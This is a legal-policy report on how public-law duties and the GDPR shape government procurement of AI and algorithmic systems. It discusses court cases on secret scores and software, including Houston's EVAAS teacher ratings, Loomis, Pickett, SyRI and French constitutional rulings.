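# Government as an AI customer: how public-law duties shape what it can buy and what vendors build

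## What binds a government buyer that does not bind a company

Public bodies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private companies to check benefit claims, detect fraud, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, recognise faces and draft documents. Banks, insurers and employers often buy much the same software, but under different rules. A company may generally do anything that no law forbids, whereas a public body may do only what some law permits and owes duties to the people it acts upon. Courts and legislatures developed most of these duties before computers existed and now apply them to officials who use software.

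These duties matter when an agency buys AI because it may lose in court if it cannot explain or correct a decision, however accurate the product is. Their effect on vendors is less obvious. A company that wants the contract has a motive to build a product the agency can lawfully use, but it may instead decide that the contract is not worth the trouble, or find that the government is willing to change the law.

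### The duties that come with public power

A public body first needs a legal basis, meaning a statute or rule that authorises it to take an action or process data for that action. A housing office may refuse a claim because the claimant earns more than the housing statute allows, but not because the claimant resembles people who turned out to be ineligible, unless the legislature has made that a ground for refusal.

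The office must usually also explain its decision in enough detail for the person to challenge it. This duty to give reasons is stronger in some countries than in others. *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) shows the variation through one hypothetical, which lawyers from eleven legal systems answered. A restaurant owner applies online for a pandemic bonus. The platform blocks the application, tells her she is not eligible without giving a reason, and does not let her apply again. When she asks the responsible office, it replies that the block was a formal refusal. German law requires written and electronic decisions to state their main factual and legal grounds, so the refusal is defective there, although the agency can repair the defect by supplying reasons during the appeal. UK common law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges impose one where fairness requires it, and the contributor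 on UK law thinks they would do so here.

A fair hearing is the chance to present one's side. In the United States it is part of procedural due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair chance to contest the decision before the state takes away liberty or property. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that people who qualify for welfare have a statutory entitlement to it, so an agency must follow fair procedures before it cuts them off. Protection is less certain for people whose first application is rejected. German courts draw a similar distinction. They do not require a hearing before an agency rejects an application, reasoning that the applicant has no existing right to lose, but most German legal scholars disagree.

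The duty of equal treatment requires an agency to decide like cases alike and to have a defensible reason for any difference. A company must not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, but it may give one customer a discount and refuse it to another without a reason. Open-records laws let citizens and journalists request documents about how an agency works, and companies have no general duty of this kind. In France, administrations with more than fifty staff must also publish the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions. Since July 2020, a French administrative decision based on an algorithm is void unless it includes a notice that an algorithm was used.

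Judicial review allows a court to examine whether the agency acted lawfully and to set the decision aside. No contributor to Zußner and Wang thought that using an algorithm would shield the refusal from a judge. In one case, a man in Amsterdam applied for pandemic support through a digital form, which displayed a message that his housing costs were too low and would not let him continue. The authority argued that a screenshot was not a decision, so he had nothing to appeal against. In 2022 the district court held that the screenshot was a decision. In the United States, claimants must show a concrete injury before a federal court will hear their case. In 2021 one such court dismissed the claim of a man who blamed a computer error at the tax service for the loss of his stimulus payment. It found that he had not shown enough injury to sue, and did not rule on the merits.

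The last duty, competitive tendering, applies to the purchase itself. Above certain contract values, a public buyer must normally publish what it wants, invite bids and judge them by criteria announced in advance, whereas a company can choose a vendor informally and change its decision soon after. The procedure is slow, but it forces the buyer to write down its needs before it chooses. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an opportunity and describes a three-step translation from a principle (such as human agency) to a requirement (an official can override any recommendation) to a clause in the tender (the system must offer an override and log both the recommendation and the final decision). The agency can then make the clause a condition of bidding, award points for doing it well, or test it with real users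 before accepting delivery. If the tender doesn't specify how much control the official gets, the vendor decides. The paper is conceptual and has no data on whether agencies that write such clauses receive what they asked for.

### What European data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, binds both companies and public authorities, but on different terms. Article 6 lists six grounds for processing personal data, including consent, the performance of a contract, a legal obligation and a task in the public interest. The last and most flexible ground, "legitimate interests", allows an organisation to process data for its own purposes unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The organisation makes this assessment first, and regulators and courts may review it afterwards.

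Article 6 of the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on "legitimate interests" to process personal data when they carry out their tasks. The regulation's preamble explains that the legislature should decide by law when an authority may process people's data. Otherwise, an agency could in effect define its own powers. Authorities must therefore normally rely on a legal obligation or a public task, and Article 6(3) requires EU or national law to lay down the basis for both.

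The difference also affects AI development. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that EU governments want to let companies train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, subject to a right to object. A ministry that wants to adapt a purchased model to its own case files cannot rely on legitimate interest and has to find a statute that covers the work.

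Article 22 covers only those automated decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank can try to rely on any of these grounds. A housing office has no contract with a claimant, and someone who needs the money to pay rent can hardly consent freely, so in practice the office has to rely on legislation.

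The leading judgment on the article came from a private dispute. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used or how much each one counted. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

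The CJEU, the EU's highest court, rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the score was poor. The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, the scoring company would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would have to but couldn't, because it generally did not know how the score was produced. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Governments can legislate exceptions, but those laws must still respect the rest of the GDPR and let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result.

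Under this reasoning, a company that sells scores to public bodies may itself be the legal decision-maker if caseworkers almost always follow its scores. The ruling has less reach when an agency runs purchased software on its own data, because the agency is then responsible for the processing. The court set no figure for "strongly", and it is not yet clear whether an official who departs from the software in one case out of five is making the decision or only approving the software's result.

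In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending these rules in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The member states have resisted that change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, would ease one exception by letting a fully automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would help a lender but not a housing office. The same draft would exempt some small businesses from part of their duty to inform people about data use, but it excludes public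 authorities from the exemption. Both changes would widen the gap between the rules for companies and those for government buyers.

The Digital Omnibus is not yet law. EU member states agreed on their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February.

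### A refused housing benefit and a refused loan

Suppose a tenant who earns €1,900 a month applies for housing benefit, which has an income limit of €1,800. The same week, the tenant asks a bank for a loan to cover rent arrears. Software refuses both applications. In a typical European country, the benefits agency and the bank would have roughly the following duties.

| Duty | Housing office | Bank |
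|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute must support both the refusal and the use of the data | Free to decline; needs a GDPR ground for the data, which may be its own legitimate interests |
| Reasons | Must normally state the facts and the rule applied | No general duty; must explain the logic of a fully automated decision on request |
| Hearing | A chance to correct the facts, before the decision or on appeal | Human review on request, if the decision was fully automated |
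| Equal treatment | Must decide like cases alike | Must not discriminate on protected grounds |
| Open records | Public may request documents on how the system works | Applicant may request their own data |
| Court review | A judge can annul the refusal and sometimes order payment | A judge can enforce particular statutes but will rarely order a loan |
| Buying the software | Published tender with announced criteria | Private negotiation |

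How hard these duties are to meet depends on what kind of software made the decision.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written, so each result can be traced to a rule. Here it compares 1,900 with 1,800 and refuses. That comparison is the reason for the refusal, and the tenant can contest it, for example by showing that €200 of the month's pay was a one-off bonus. Such a system can satisfy the housing office's duties, but it does not necessarily do so. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, infers that the platform that turned away the restaurant owner was rule-based. Its designers could have shown her which condition she failed and let her correct a mistake, but they did neither. Rules also suit only some decisions. German law allows full automation only where the official has no discretion or judgement to exercise, and several Spanish regions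 have similar limits. A claim that depends on whether a tenant left the previous home "without good reason" is poorly suited to such a system.

A fixed statistical model is fitted to past data and not changed while in use. It might give the tenant a 23 per cent chance of defaulting on the loan. A competent vendor can show which inputs raised that figure, and because the model does not change, an expert can run the same case again and get the same number. The figure is close to what the bank wants to know. But the housing office's decision depends by statute on whether this tenant earns more than €1,800, not on how often similar tenants do. However well the vendor explains a probability, the statute does not make it a ground for the decision. The office could more plausibly use the model to choose files for a closer look. American agencies used AI in roughly that way in their pandemic programmes,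 mostly to detect fraudulent claims, according to the US contributors to Zußner and Wang.

A self-learning system revises its own criteria during use, without a person approving each change. Two tenants with identical circumstances might then get different answers a few days apart, and no official could say when anyone decided to change the criteria. A bank can accept much of this, since lenders often change how much risk they take, provided it can still explain each refusal. For the housing office, the drift threatens both equal treatment and the legal basis for its decisions. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that a public buyer limit autonomous learning in the contract, require notice of changes and reserve the right to approve updates. Approving every update solves the problem, but it turns the product into a series of fixed models, so the buyer gives up autonomous learning.

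Large language models (LLMs) are trained on large amounts of text and generate text or take actions in response to instructions. An LLM can write the tenant a clear and courteous refusal letter, but the reasons in the letter are also generated text and may not be what produced the refusal. The model may also answer differently when asked twice, and a vendor that hosts it may replace the version between the decision and the appeal. Logs and a frozen version help reconstruct the decision but do not establish that the stated reason was the actual one. Two uses avoid most of the difficulty. An official can decide the claim and have the LLM draft the letter, provided the official really checks it. Or programmers can have the LLM turn the statute into code, which lawyers then review, and a rule-based system then decides the tenant's claim.

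Most of the contributors to Zußner and Wang who addressed the point thought that the type of algorithm would make little or no difference to the legal standard. The German contributors said explicitly that the standard for giving reasons stays the same whatever the method. In practice, that standard is harder to meet with a complex model, because a rule-based system can meet it with one printed line, while any other system may need expert evidence, logs and the vendor's cooperation. The contributors on Italy and on the EU's own institutions were more doubtful about machine learning for that reason.

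### Where the contrast is weaker

The comparison above flatters the idea that public buyers are special, and two facts count against it.

Some companies must explain their decisions too. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons. It has applied to credit algorithms for decades, since long before most agencies bought anything called AI. SCHUFA, which lost its argument, is also a private company with private customers, and employers and insurers have rules of their own. A duty to explain therefore does little to distinguish government from companies. What sets government apart is that it must have a statutory basis for its actions, open its files to outsiders, face broad judicial review and buy through public tender.

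Governments also have exemptions that companies lack. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and a separate, looser directive governs data processing by the police. Open-records laws commonly protect classified papers and investigative methods. In the United States, the federal government and the states, unlike software companies, are immune from many suits for damages unless they consent. A state can also pass a law authorising automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR would otherwise restrict, which a company cannot do. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as examples. Even ordinary public-law duties have exceptions. German law, for instance, does not require reasons for some mass and automated decisions where the case does not call for them.

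Public-law duties most constrain decisions about named people in ordinary administration, such as benefits, licences, schools and taxes. They constrain intelligence, defence and parts of policing much less, and some of the largest AI contracts are in these areas.

### What a vendor can do, and what its choice proves

A vendor whose product does not fit these duties can change it, for instance by replacing a learned score with written rules, adding an override or freezing the model between approved versions. It can instead leave the product unchanged and give the agency, a court or an outside auditor the documents and access they need to test it. Either approach makes the system more auditable, meaning that someone other than the vendor can test it and reconstruct its results. Only changes such as the override add to buyer control, which is the agency's power to configure, override, suspend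 or replace the system.

The vendor can also refuse. It may invoke trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that the law protects because the owner keeps it confidential. Conticelli finds that legal systems still differ on how far such claims should limit transparency when a private company wrote the algorithm. The vendor may also reject terms on how the agency will use the system. A vendor that refuses or cannot comply may lose the customer, because the agency cancels, a court stops the programme or a rival wins the next tender. The last possibility is that the vendor does nothing and the rule is weakened, through an amended statute, a new exemption or a contract clause softened between draft and signature.

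Several of these can happen in one dispute, and the order matters. For example, a company may refuse disclosure for years, lose in court and then publish a little more than the judgment required.

If a vendor adds decision logs and an explanation screen a year after a court rules against an agency, the ruling may not be the reason. Banks may have asked for the same screen because credit law required it of them. The vendor may have wanted protection against lawsuits, copied a competitor, or found that its engineers needed the logs to fix faults. General regulation may also explain the change. The Council of the EU's June draft would place a duty of data protection by design directly on companies that process data for others, whether the customer was a ministry or a supermarket. The EU's AI Act likewise puts duties on suppliers of high-risk systems in both the public and private sectors.

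Selection alone can make it look as if vendors have adapted their products. An agency that rejects every opaque bid ends up with auditable software even if no vendor has rewritten any code. The rejected products remain on sale to everyone else.

Better evidence would link the change to the public customer. A tender might require a feature the product lacked, and dates might show that the vendor added it afterwards. A vendor might sell governments a version with controls that its commercial version lacks, or withdraw a product from public agencies while still selling it to companies. Testimony, contracts and internal correspondence can show the motive, but companies seldom publish them, and they usually come out only through a lawsuit or records request.

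## Secret scores in American courts: Houston's teachers, Loomis and Pickett

When a vendor keeps its method secret and a public body uses the result against someone, a court can order the vendor to disclose the method, accept the secrecy, or stop the public body from using the result. Between 2016 and 2021, courts in Wisconsin, Texas and New Jersey each faced this choice and reached different results. The vendor was not a party in any of the three cases.

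### A score that Houston's teachers could not check

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. It licensed the calculation, called the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS. "Value-added" means the part of the students' progress that the model attributes to the teacher.

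The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlined the method in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The software compares the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average for that grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, and uses the ratio to place the teacher in one of five bands. A ratio from −1 up to 1 means no detectable difference from the average, and anything under −2 is "well below". If a teacher's students fall 4 points short of the average growth and the standard error is 2, the ratio is −2.00, which is one band above the bottom. A shortfall of 4.02 points gives −2.01 and the worst rating. An expert for the teachers testified that such a small difference in the ratio means nothing.

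In 2012 the district made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. By its own count, it removed 20 to 25 per cent of them in each of three school years. Teachers have a property interest in their jobs while a contract runs, so procedural due process applies. Earlier rulings in that part of the country require the employer to state the cause of a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it.

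Houston could not do that, because it did not know how SAS had arrived at the scores. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to. A teacher received a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to her and the share of their teaching credited to her. With these she could spot a wrong name on the list but not recalculate her score. The teachers' expert, who saw far more of the code than any teacher would, could not reproduce the scores either.

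In a list of frequently asked questions, the district explained why it would not recalculate a score that contained a mistake. SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, the district would have to pay again, and the new run could change every other teacher's report. The opinion does not give the equations, but the outline of the method suggests why one correction could affect other scores. The scores are relative, so one teacher's students help set the standard for others, and several teachers may share the credit for one student. If a clerk moves a wrongly assigned student from one teacher's list to another's, at least two scores change. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher would need the data behind everyone's scores to verify her own.

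Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to question its director. Houston argued that its case was different because a hearing officer could treat the EVAAS score as one factor and disregard it. Smith did not believe that an officer would feel free to disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

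### Ending the use without opening the model

Houston also argued that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If an agency bases high-stakes decisions on a secret algorithm that people cannot check, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". On this reasoning, due process limits how an agency uses a score, and Houston could still have used EVAAS to decide which teachers to offer extra training, since nobody would lose a job over it.

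The teachers lost their three other claims. They argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for judging anyone. The court replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. The teachers also argued that the system was too vague to tell them how to improve, but they knew roughly what the score measured and that a low one could cost them their jobs. Their equal protection claim challenged an alleged policy of making principals' classroom ratings match the scores, but Smith did not see how that practice classified people. Under the ruling, a school district may use a crude score if the people it dismisses can check how it was calculated.

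The ruling denied the district's request to dispose of the due process claim without a trial. It was not a final judgment, and a trial court's opinion does not bind other courts. The parties settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' national union, the AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with faculty members to discuss its appraisal process, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) also reported that the district had stopped using EVAAS. A union statement that Ravitch (2017) reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because Houston had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. That is the winning side's reading, but it implies that a score teachers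 could verify might have been acceptable.

SAS lost Houston as a customer before the court ruled. The district told the court that it had ended the contract in 2016, two years after the teachers sued and a year before Smith's opinion. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the district also said it was still considering value-added products, including EVAAS. Neither the opinion nor the reported settlement terms required SAS to change anything. To satisfy Smith, SAS would probably have had to release more than code, because checking one teacher's score required the test records of children across the state. The teachers did not seek damages, unlike the people in Michigan who sued the vendors of a system for detecting unemployment fraud.

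### Loomis: a secret score with a warning attached

A year before the Houston opinion, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed a judge to consider a secret risk score at sentencing. Eric Loomis was appealing a six-year sentence for attempting to flee the police. The sentencing judge had received a background report with results from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its charts. The report included a warning that the scores were meant for choosing treatment and supervision and should not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how it calculated the scores. Loomis said he therefore could not challenge their scientific validity, and he asked for a new sentencing hearing.

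Loomis lost. The court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score if it is used properly and does not determine the sentence. The judge in this case had independent reasons for the same conclusion. Loomis could also check the answers about himself that went into the assessment, though he could not see how Northpointe weighted them. The court required written warnings in future cases. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that these must mention the proprietary method and the lack of validation in Wisconsin. The warnings are a weak safeguard because they give the defendant no new way to find an error, and a judge who reads that the weights are secret still does not know how far to discount the score.

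Northpointe did not have to do anything to comply, because state officials prepare the report that carries the warnings. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the court's concerns about the tool and the need for warning labels. But the case also gave the vendor a sales argument. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page from equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, has the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

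### Pickett: access to the code under a protective order

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and recovered two guns and a ski mask. Ordinary DNA analysis pointed to Pickett as the main source of two samples from the mask but could not interpret the traces on the guns. Prosecutors sent that data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company whose TrueAllele software analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person had. TrueAllele linked Pickett to one of the guns.

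New Jersey admits a novel scientific method in criminal trials only if the relevant scientific field generally accepts it. At the hearing on that question, Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code before they cross-examined Mark Perlin, its inventor. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code on an isolated computer, under video surveillance, taking notes by hand. The expert would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach of these terms. Perlin argued that an inspection was pointless because reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

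In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division used that estimate against the company, reasoning that it showed that reading the code and taking notes by hand was no real review. The judges held that a defendant who shows a particular need must get the code and the development records, including bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. A trial judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case. The court noted that civil courts routinely order companies to show source code to their opponents on similar terms. Spanish and Italian courts have weighed similar secrecy claims over public bodies' software.

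Eighteen courts had already refused to order a review of TrueAllele's code, but their decisions did not persuade the New Jersey judges. Those courts had relied on Perlin's testimony, on one another's decisions, and on validation studies, and Perlin had written six of the seven studies that were peer-reviewed. The judges also thought that testing could not replace a review of the code. A technician can compare a breathalyser with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, so someone has to check whether the code does what the published method says.

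Their evidence that code review catches what testing misses was less solid. Nobody had shown an error in TrueAllele, and both examples came from other programs. A review of New York City's own DNA program had revealed an undocumented step that, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The other example was STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but the court conceded in its opinion that testing had found those errors first. STRmix (2021) complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that they cited a paper by STRmix's creator, which argued that even the New York flaw was minor and had also been found through testing.

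### Why the three results differ

| | Houston | Loomis | Pickett |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | Teachers' jobs | Six years in prison | A murder conviction |
| Weight of the result | Defined who was "ineffective" | One factor among several | Tied the defendant to a gun |
| What the challenger wanted | An end to the use | A new sentencing hearing | The source code |
| What the court did | Let the claim go to trial | Upheld the sentence, required warnings | Ordered access under a protective order |

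A person needs a legally protected interest to win a due process claim, but the seriousness of that interest does not explain the pattern in these cases, since Loomis won less than the Houston teachers although he had more at stake. In Tennessee, teachers who had missed out on bonuses under a related SAS score lost a similar case in 2016, partly because the court found that they had no property right in a bonus.

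The weight officials gave the score is a stronger distinction between Houston and *Loomis*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas cited *Loomis* as a case about a "non-determinative factor". Houston's school district had also argued that its score was not determinative, but the argument failed because the district's own targets and policies contradicted it. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU similarly considered how strongly lenders drew on the credit score. Such a test depends on what the challenger can prove about how officials usually use the score. A school district's memos and targets can serve as evidence, but a judge who gives other reasons for a sentence may have been swayed by the score without leaving any record of it.

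Only Pickett got the code, because of the remedy he sought. Houston's teachers wanted the district to stop using the scores, which it could do without SAS. Pickett wanted to show that the software was unreliable before a jury heard the TrueAllele evidence, and his expert needed the code for that. The New Jersey order applies only if the state relies on the software, so a prosecutor can still protect the vendor's secret by dropping the evidence, much as Houston could by giving up the scores. That is harder for a prosecutor who has to prove a murder than for a school district, which can have principals observe lessons instead.

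### TrueAllele after Pickett

Other defendants soon benefited. On 26 February 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) quoted *Pickett* in *United States v. Ellis* and refused to quash a subpoena for the code, subject to a protective order. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting disclosure, called it the first federal ruling on the issue. In the two cases The Markup followed, defence teams were at first limited to a read-only iPad with pen and paper, but later won an electronic copy they could run and test.

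It is harder to show that Cybergenetics changed its general practice. The company now says it gives legal teams a working copy of TrueAllele and confidential access to the source code, subject to its access policies. But it already offered online testing and supervised inspection before the New Jersey ruling, and the judges found the inspection terms inadequate. In a 2026 column for Forensic Magazine, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, Perlin still argues that experts should test the software rather than spend years reading it. According to Forensic Magazine, STRmix has never claimed trade secrecy in court, so a vendor in this market can evidently survive without the claim.

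The most important recent decision favoured Perlin. On 26 March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the use of TrueAllele against a man convicted of illegally possessing a gun. Bove (2026), writing for the court in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, held that the evidence was admissible without the defence having the source code. Federal courts consider whether a method is reliable enough, which depends partly on whether it can be tested. An expert can test TrueAllele without the source code by mixing the DNA of known people and counting how often the software identifies the wrong ones. Anderson's lawyers had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles. Bove refused to allow a "fishing expedition" beyond that.

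Tests of this kind measure how often the software points to the wrong person. They are less useful for checking whether a particular likelihood ratio is the right size, which was the worry in New Jersey. TrueAllele had given a ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson. Cybergenetics ran the same data through five other programs, and Bove described their results as similar. But the figures in Perlin's column range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a ten-billion-fold difference, and two versions of the same program gave 1,710 and 2.56 trillion. Perlin answers that all five programs linked Anderson to the gun and that the most powerful ones came closest to TrueAllele. That supports the link to Anderson, but it is weaker support for giving a jury the figure of 11.5 trillion.

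*Anderson* leaves some room for orders like the one in *Ellis*, because it decided what the government must show before an expert may testify, while *Ellis* enforced a subpoena. Still, a Pennsylvania trial judge who reads Bove's remark that the admissibility rule "is not a criminal discovery device" will probably be slower to order disclosure. Other courts have also sided with the company. The Appellate Court of Maryland upheld TrueAllele evidence in 2024, and the state's highest court declined to review the case in January 2025, as Cybergenetics' *Maryland reliability ruling holds* (2025) reports. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) adds a 2025 Louisiana Supreme Court ruling and lists nine appellate decisions on the software's reliability, all favourable. *Pickett* is not among them because it decided only who may see the code.

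Access to source code has not kept such evidence out of New Jersey's courts either. In March 2025 a trial judge refused to exclude STRmix results from the case against Paul Caneiro, where the defence had been able to review source code but called the review limited (New Jersey Superior Court, 2025). In June 2026, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*, the state's Supreme Court ordered a full hearing on fingerprint evidence and held that a century of acceptance by judges did not prove it reliable. That point is close to one in *Pickett*. The fingerprint case does not involve software, but it makes a long list of favourable rulings less useful to a vendor in the state. Federal trial judges in New Jersey must follow *Anderson*, so a defendant there now has a better claim to the code in a state court than in a federal one.

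## European rulings on which kinds of model the state may use

The leading European cases challenged the statutes that authorized the software, whereas Houston's teachers, Loomis and Pickett each challenged a result that officials had already used against them. French senators and civil-liberties groups in three other countries brought the European cases between 2018 and 2023, and the judges had to decide what kind of model a law may let officials use.

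### France: no unapproved changes to the rules

In 2018 the French parliament adapted the country's data protection law to the GDPR. One clause let public bodies make decisions about individuals using only an algorithm. A group of senators referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court that can review a French statute before it takes effect. They feared that a self-learning algorithm could change the rules it applied, so that officials would not know the rule behind their own decisions and nobody could publish it in advance. In their view, the government would in effect have handed its power to make regulations to software.

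The judges tested the clause against the constitutional provision on that power and against the guarantee of rights in the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the clause but read it narrowly. An algorithm may decide alone only by applying criteria the responsible authority has set in advance, and it may not apply any rule that is not already in the law.

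Several safeguards had persuaded the judges. The agency must tell people that an algorithm produced the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. People can appeal to the agency, which may not rely on the algorithm alone to decide the appeal, and a court can demand details of how the algorithm works. An algorithm that decides alone may not use sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions. The Conseil concluded from the duty to explain that an algorithm may not decide alone if the agency cannot describe how it works without revealing a secret that French records law protects, such as a defence secret. Judge Smith had treated SAS's trade secrets in much the same way in Houston.

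Finally, the Conseil addressed the senators' main worry by requiring the authority to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain to each person, in detail and in plain terms, how it handled their case. The Conseil concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the authority cannot be the only basis for a decision.

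A French housing office could therefore automate the income test from the earlier example. It could also use a model that had learned from past cases, as long as staff could explain each result in detail and approved each revision to the model. Since the ban covers only decisions made without an official, a caseworker may consult a self-learning system before deciding.

That last limit soon affected a ruling on university admissions. Many French universities used algorithms to help sort applicants, and a students' union challenged a law that restricted access to those algorithms. The judges let the restriction stand, partly because an admissions panel had to assess each application and the algorithm could not decide alone (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). But they required each university, after admissions were over, to publish the criteria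 it had used.

### SyRI: a simple model that nobody could check

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was the Dutch government's system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, formed a partnership and asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI on their combined records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing, and the judges who later reviewed the law found it hard to think of any personal data the list left out.

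An agency replaced names with pseudonyms and linked the files. A risk model then gave each person points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential hit. In an invented example where a mismatch in household status scored 4, an undeclared bank account scored 5 and the threshold was 8, a person would need both signs to become a potential hit. Analysts at the labour inspectorate reviewed the potential hits, removed obvious errors and issued "risk reports", which the public bodies could use to start an investigation. Nobody had to tell the person that a report existed.

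Civil-liberties groups and a trade union federation sued the State. They said that SyRI used deep learning, a form of machine learning that fits many-layered models to large amounts of data. The State replied that SyRI compared existing records using a "simple decision tree". It gave the easily understood example of a person who claimed social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. But the State would not disclose the actual warning signs or their weights, because people might change their behaviour to avoid them.

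The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) held that the provisions on SyRI were not binding because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, and a state that interferes with it must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the people affected. The court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, although the law allowed it. It could not confirm the State's description of the model, because the State had given it nothing to check the description against. It also could not see how someone named in a risk report could defend themselves. The State had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, and without seeing the model, the court could not rule out that SyRI linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background.

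A simple model can still be unlawful. If the State described SyRI correctly, it was a rule-based system, and it failed in court because the government kept the rules secret. No vendor's trade secret prevented disclosure, unlike in Houston.

The court did not reject risk profiles in principle. It distinguished earlier Dutch cases in which agencies had compared a limited set of data using profiles with an objective justification. It also left open whether the State could keep the model secret if other safeguards compensated for the secrecy. One missing safeguard was an independent review of each project as a whole before it began. Each participant checked only whether its own data were needed, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. An agency with good reason to hide its criteria from fraudsters might therefore satisfy a court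 by showing them to an independent reviewer, but the judges did not say how much review would be enough. They also refused to order the State to give the claimants its risk models.

### Air passengers and criteria set in advance

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data, known as passenger name records, to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with lists of wanted people and with criteria meant to find suspects the police do not yet know about. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive, and the country's constitutional court referred the case to the CJEU.

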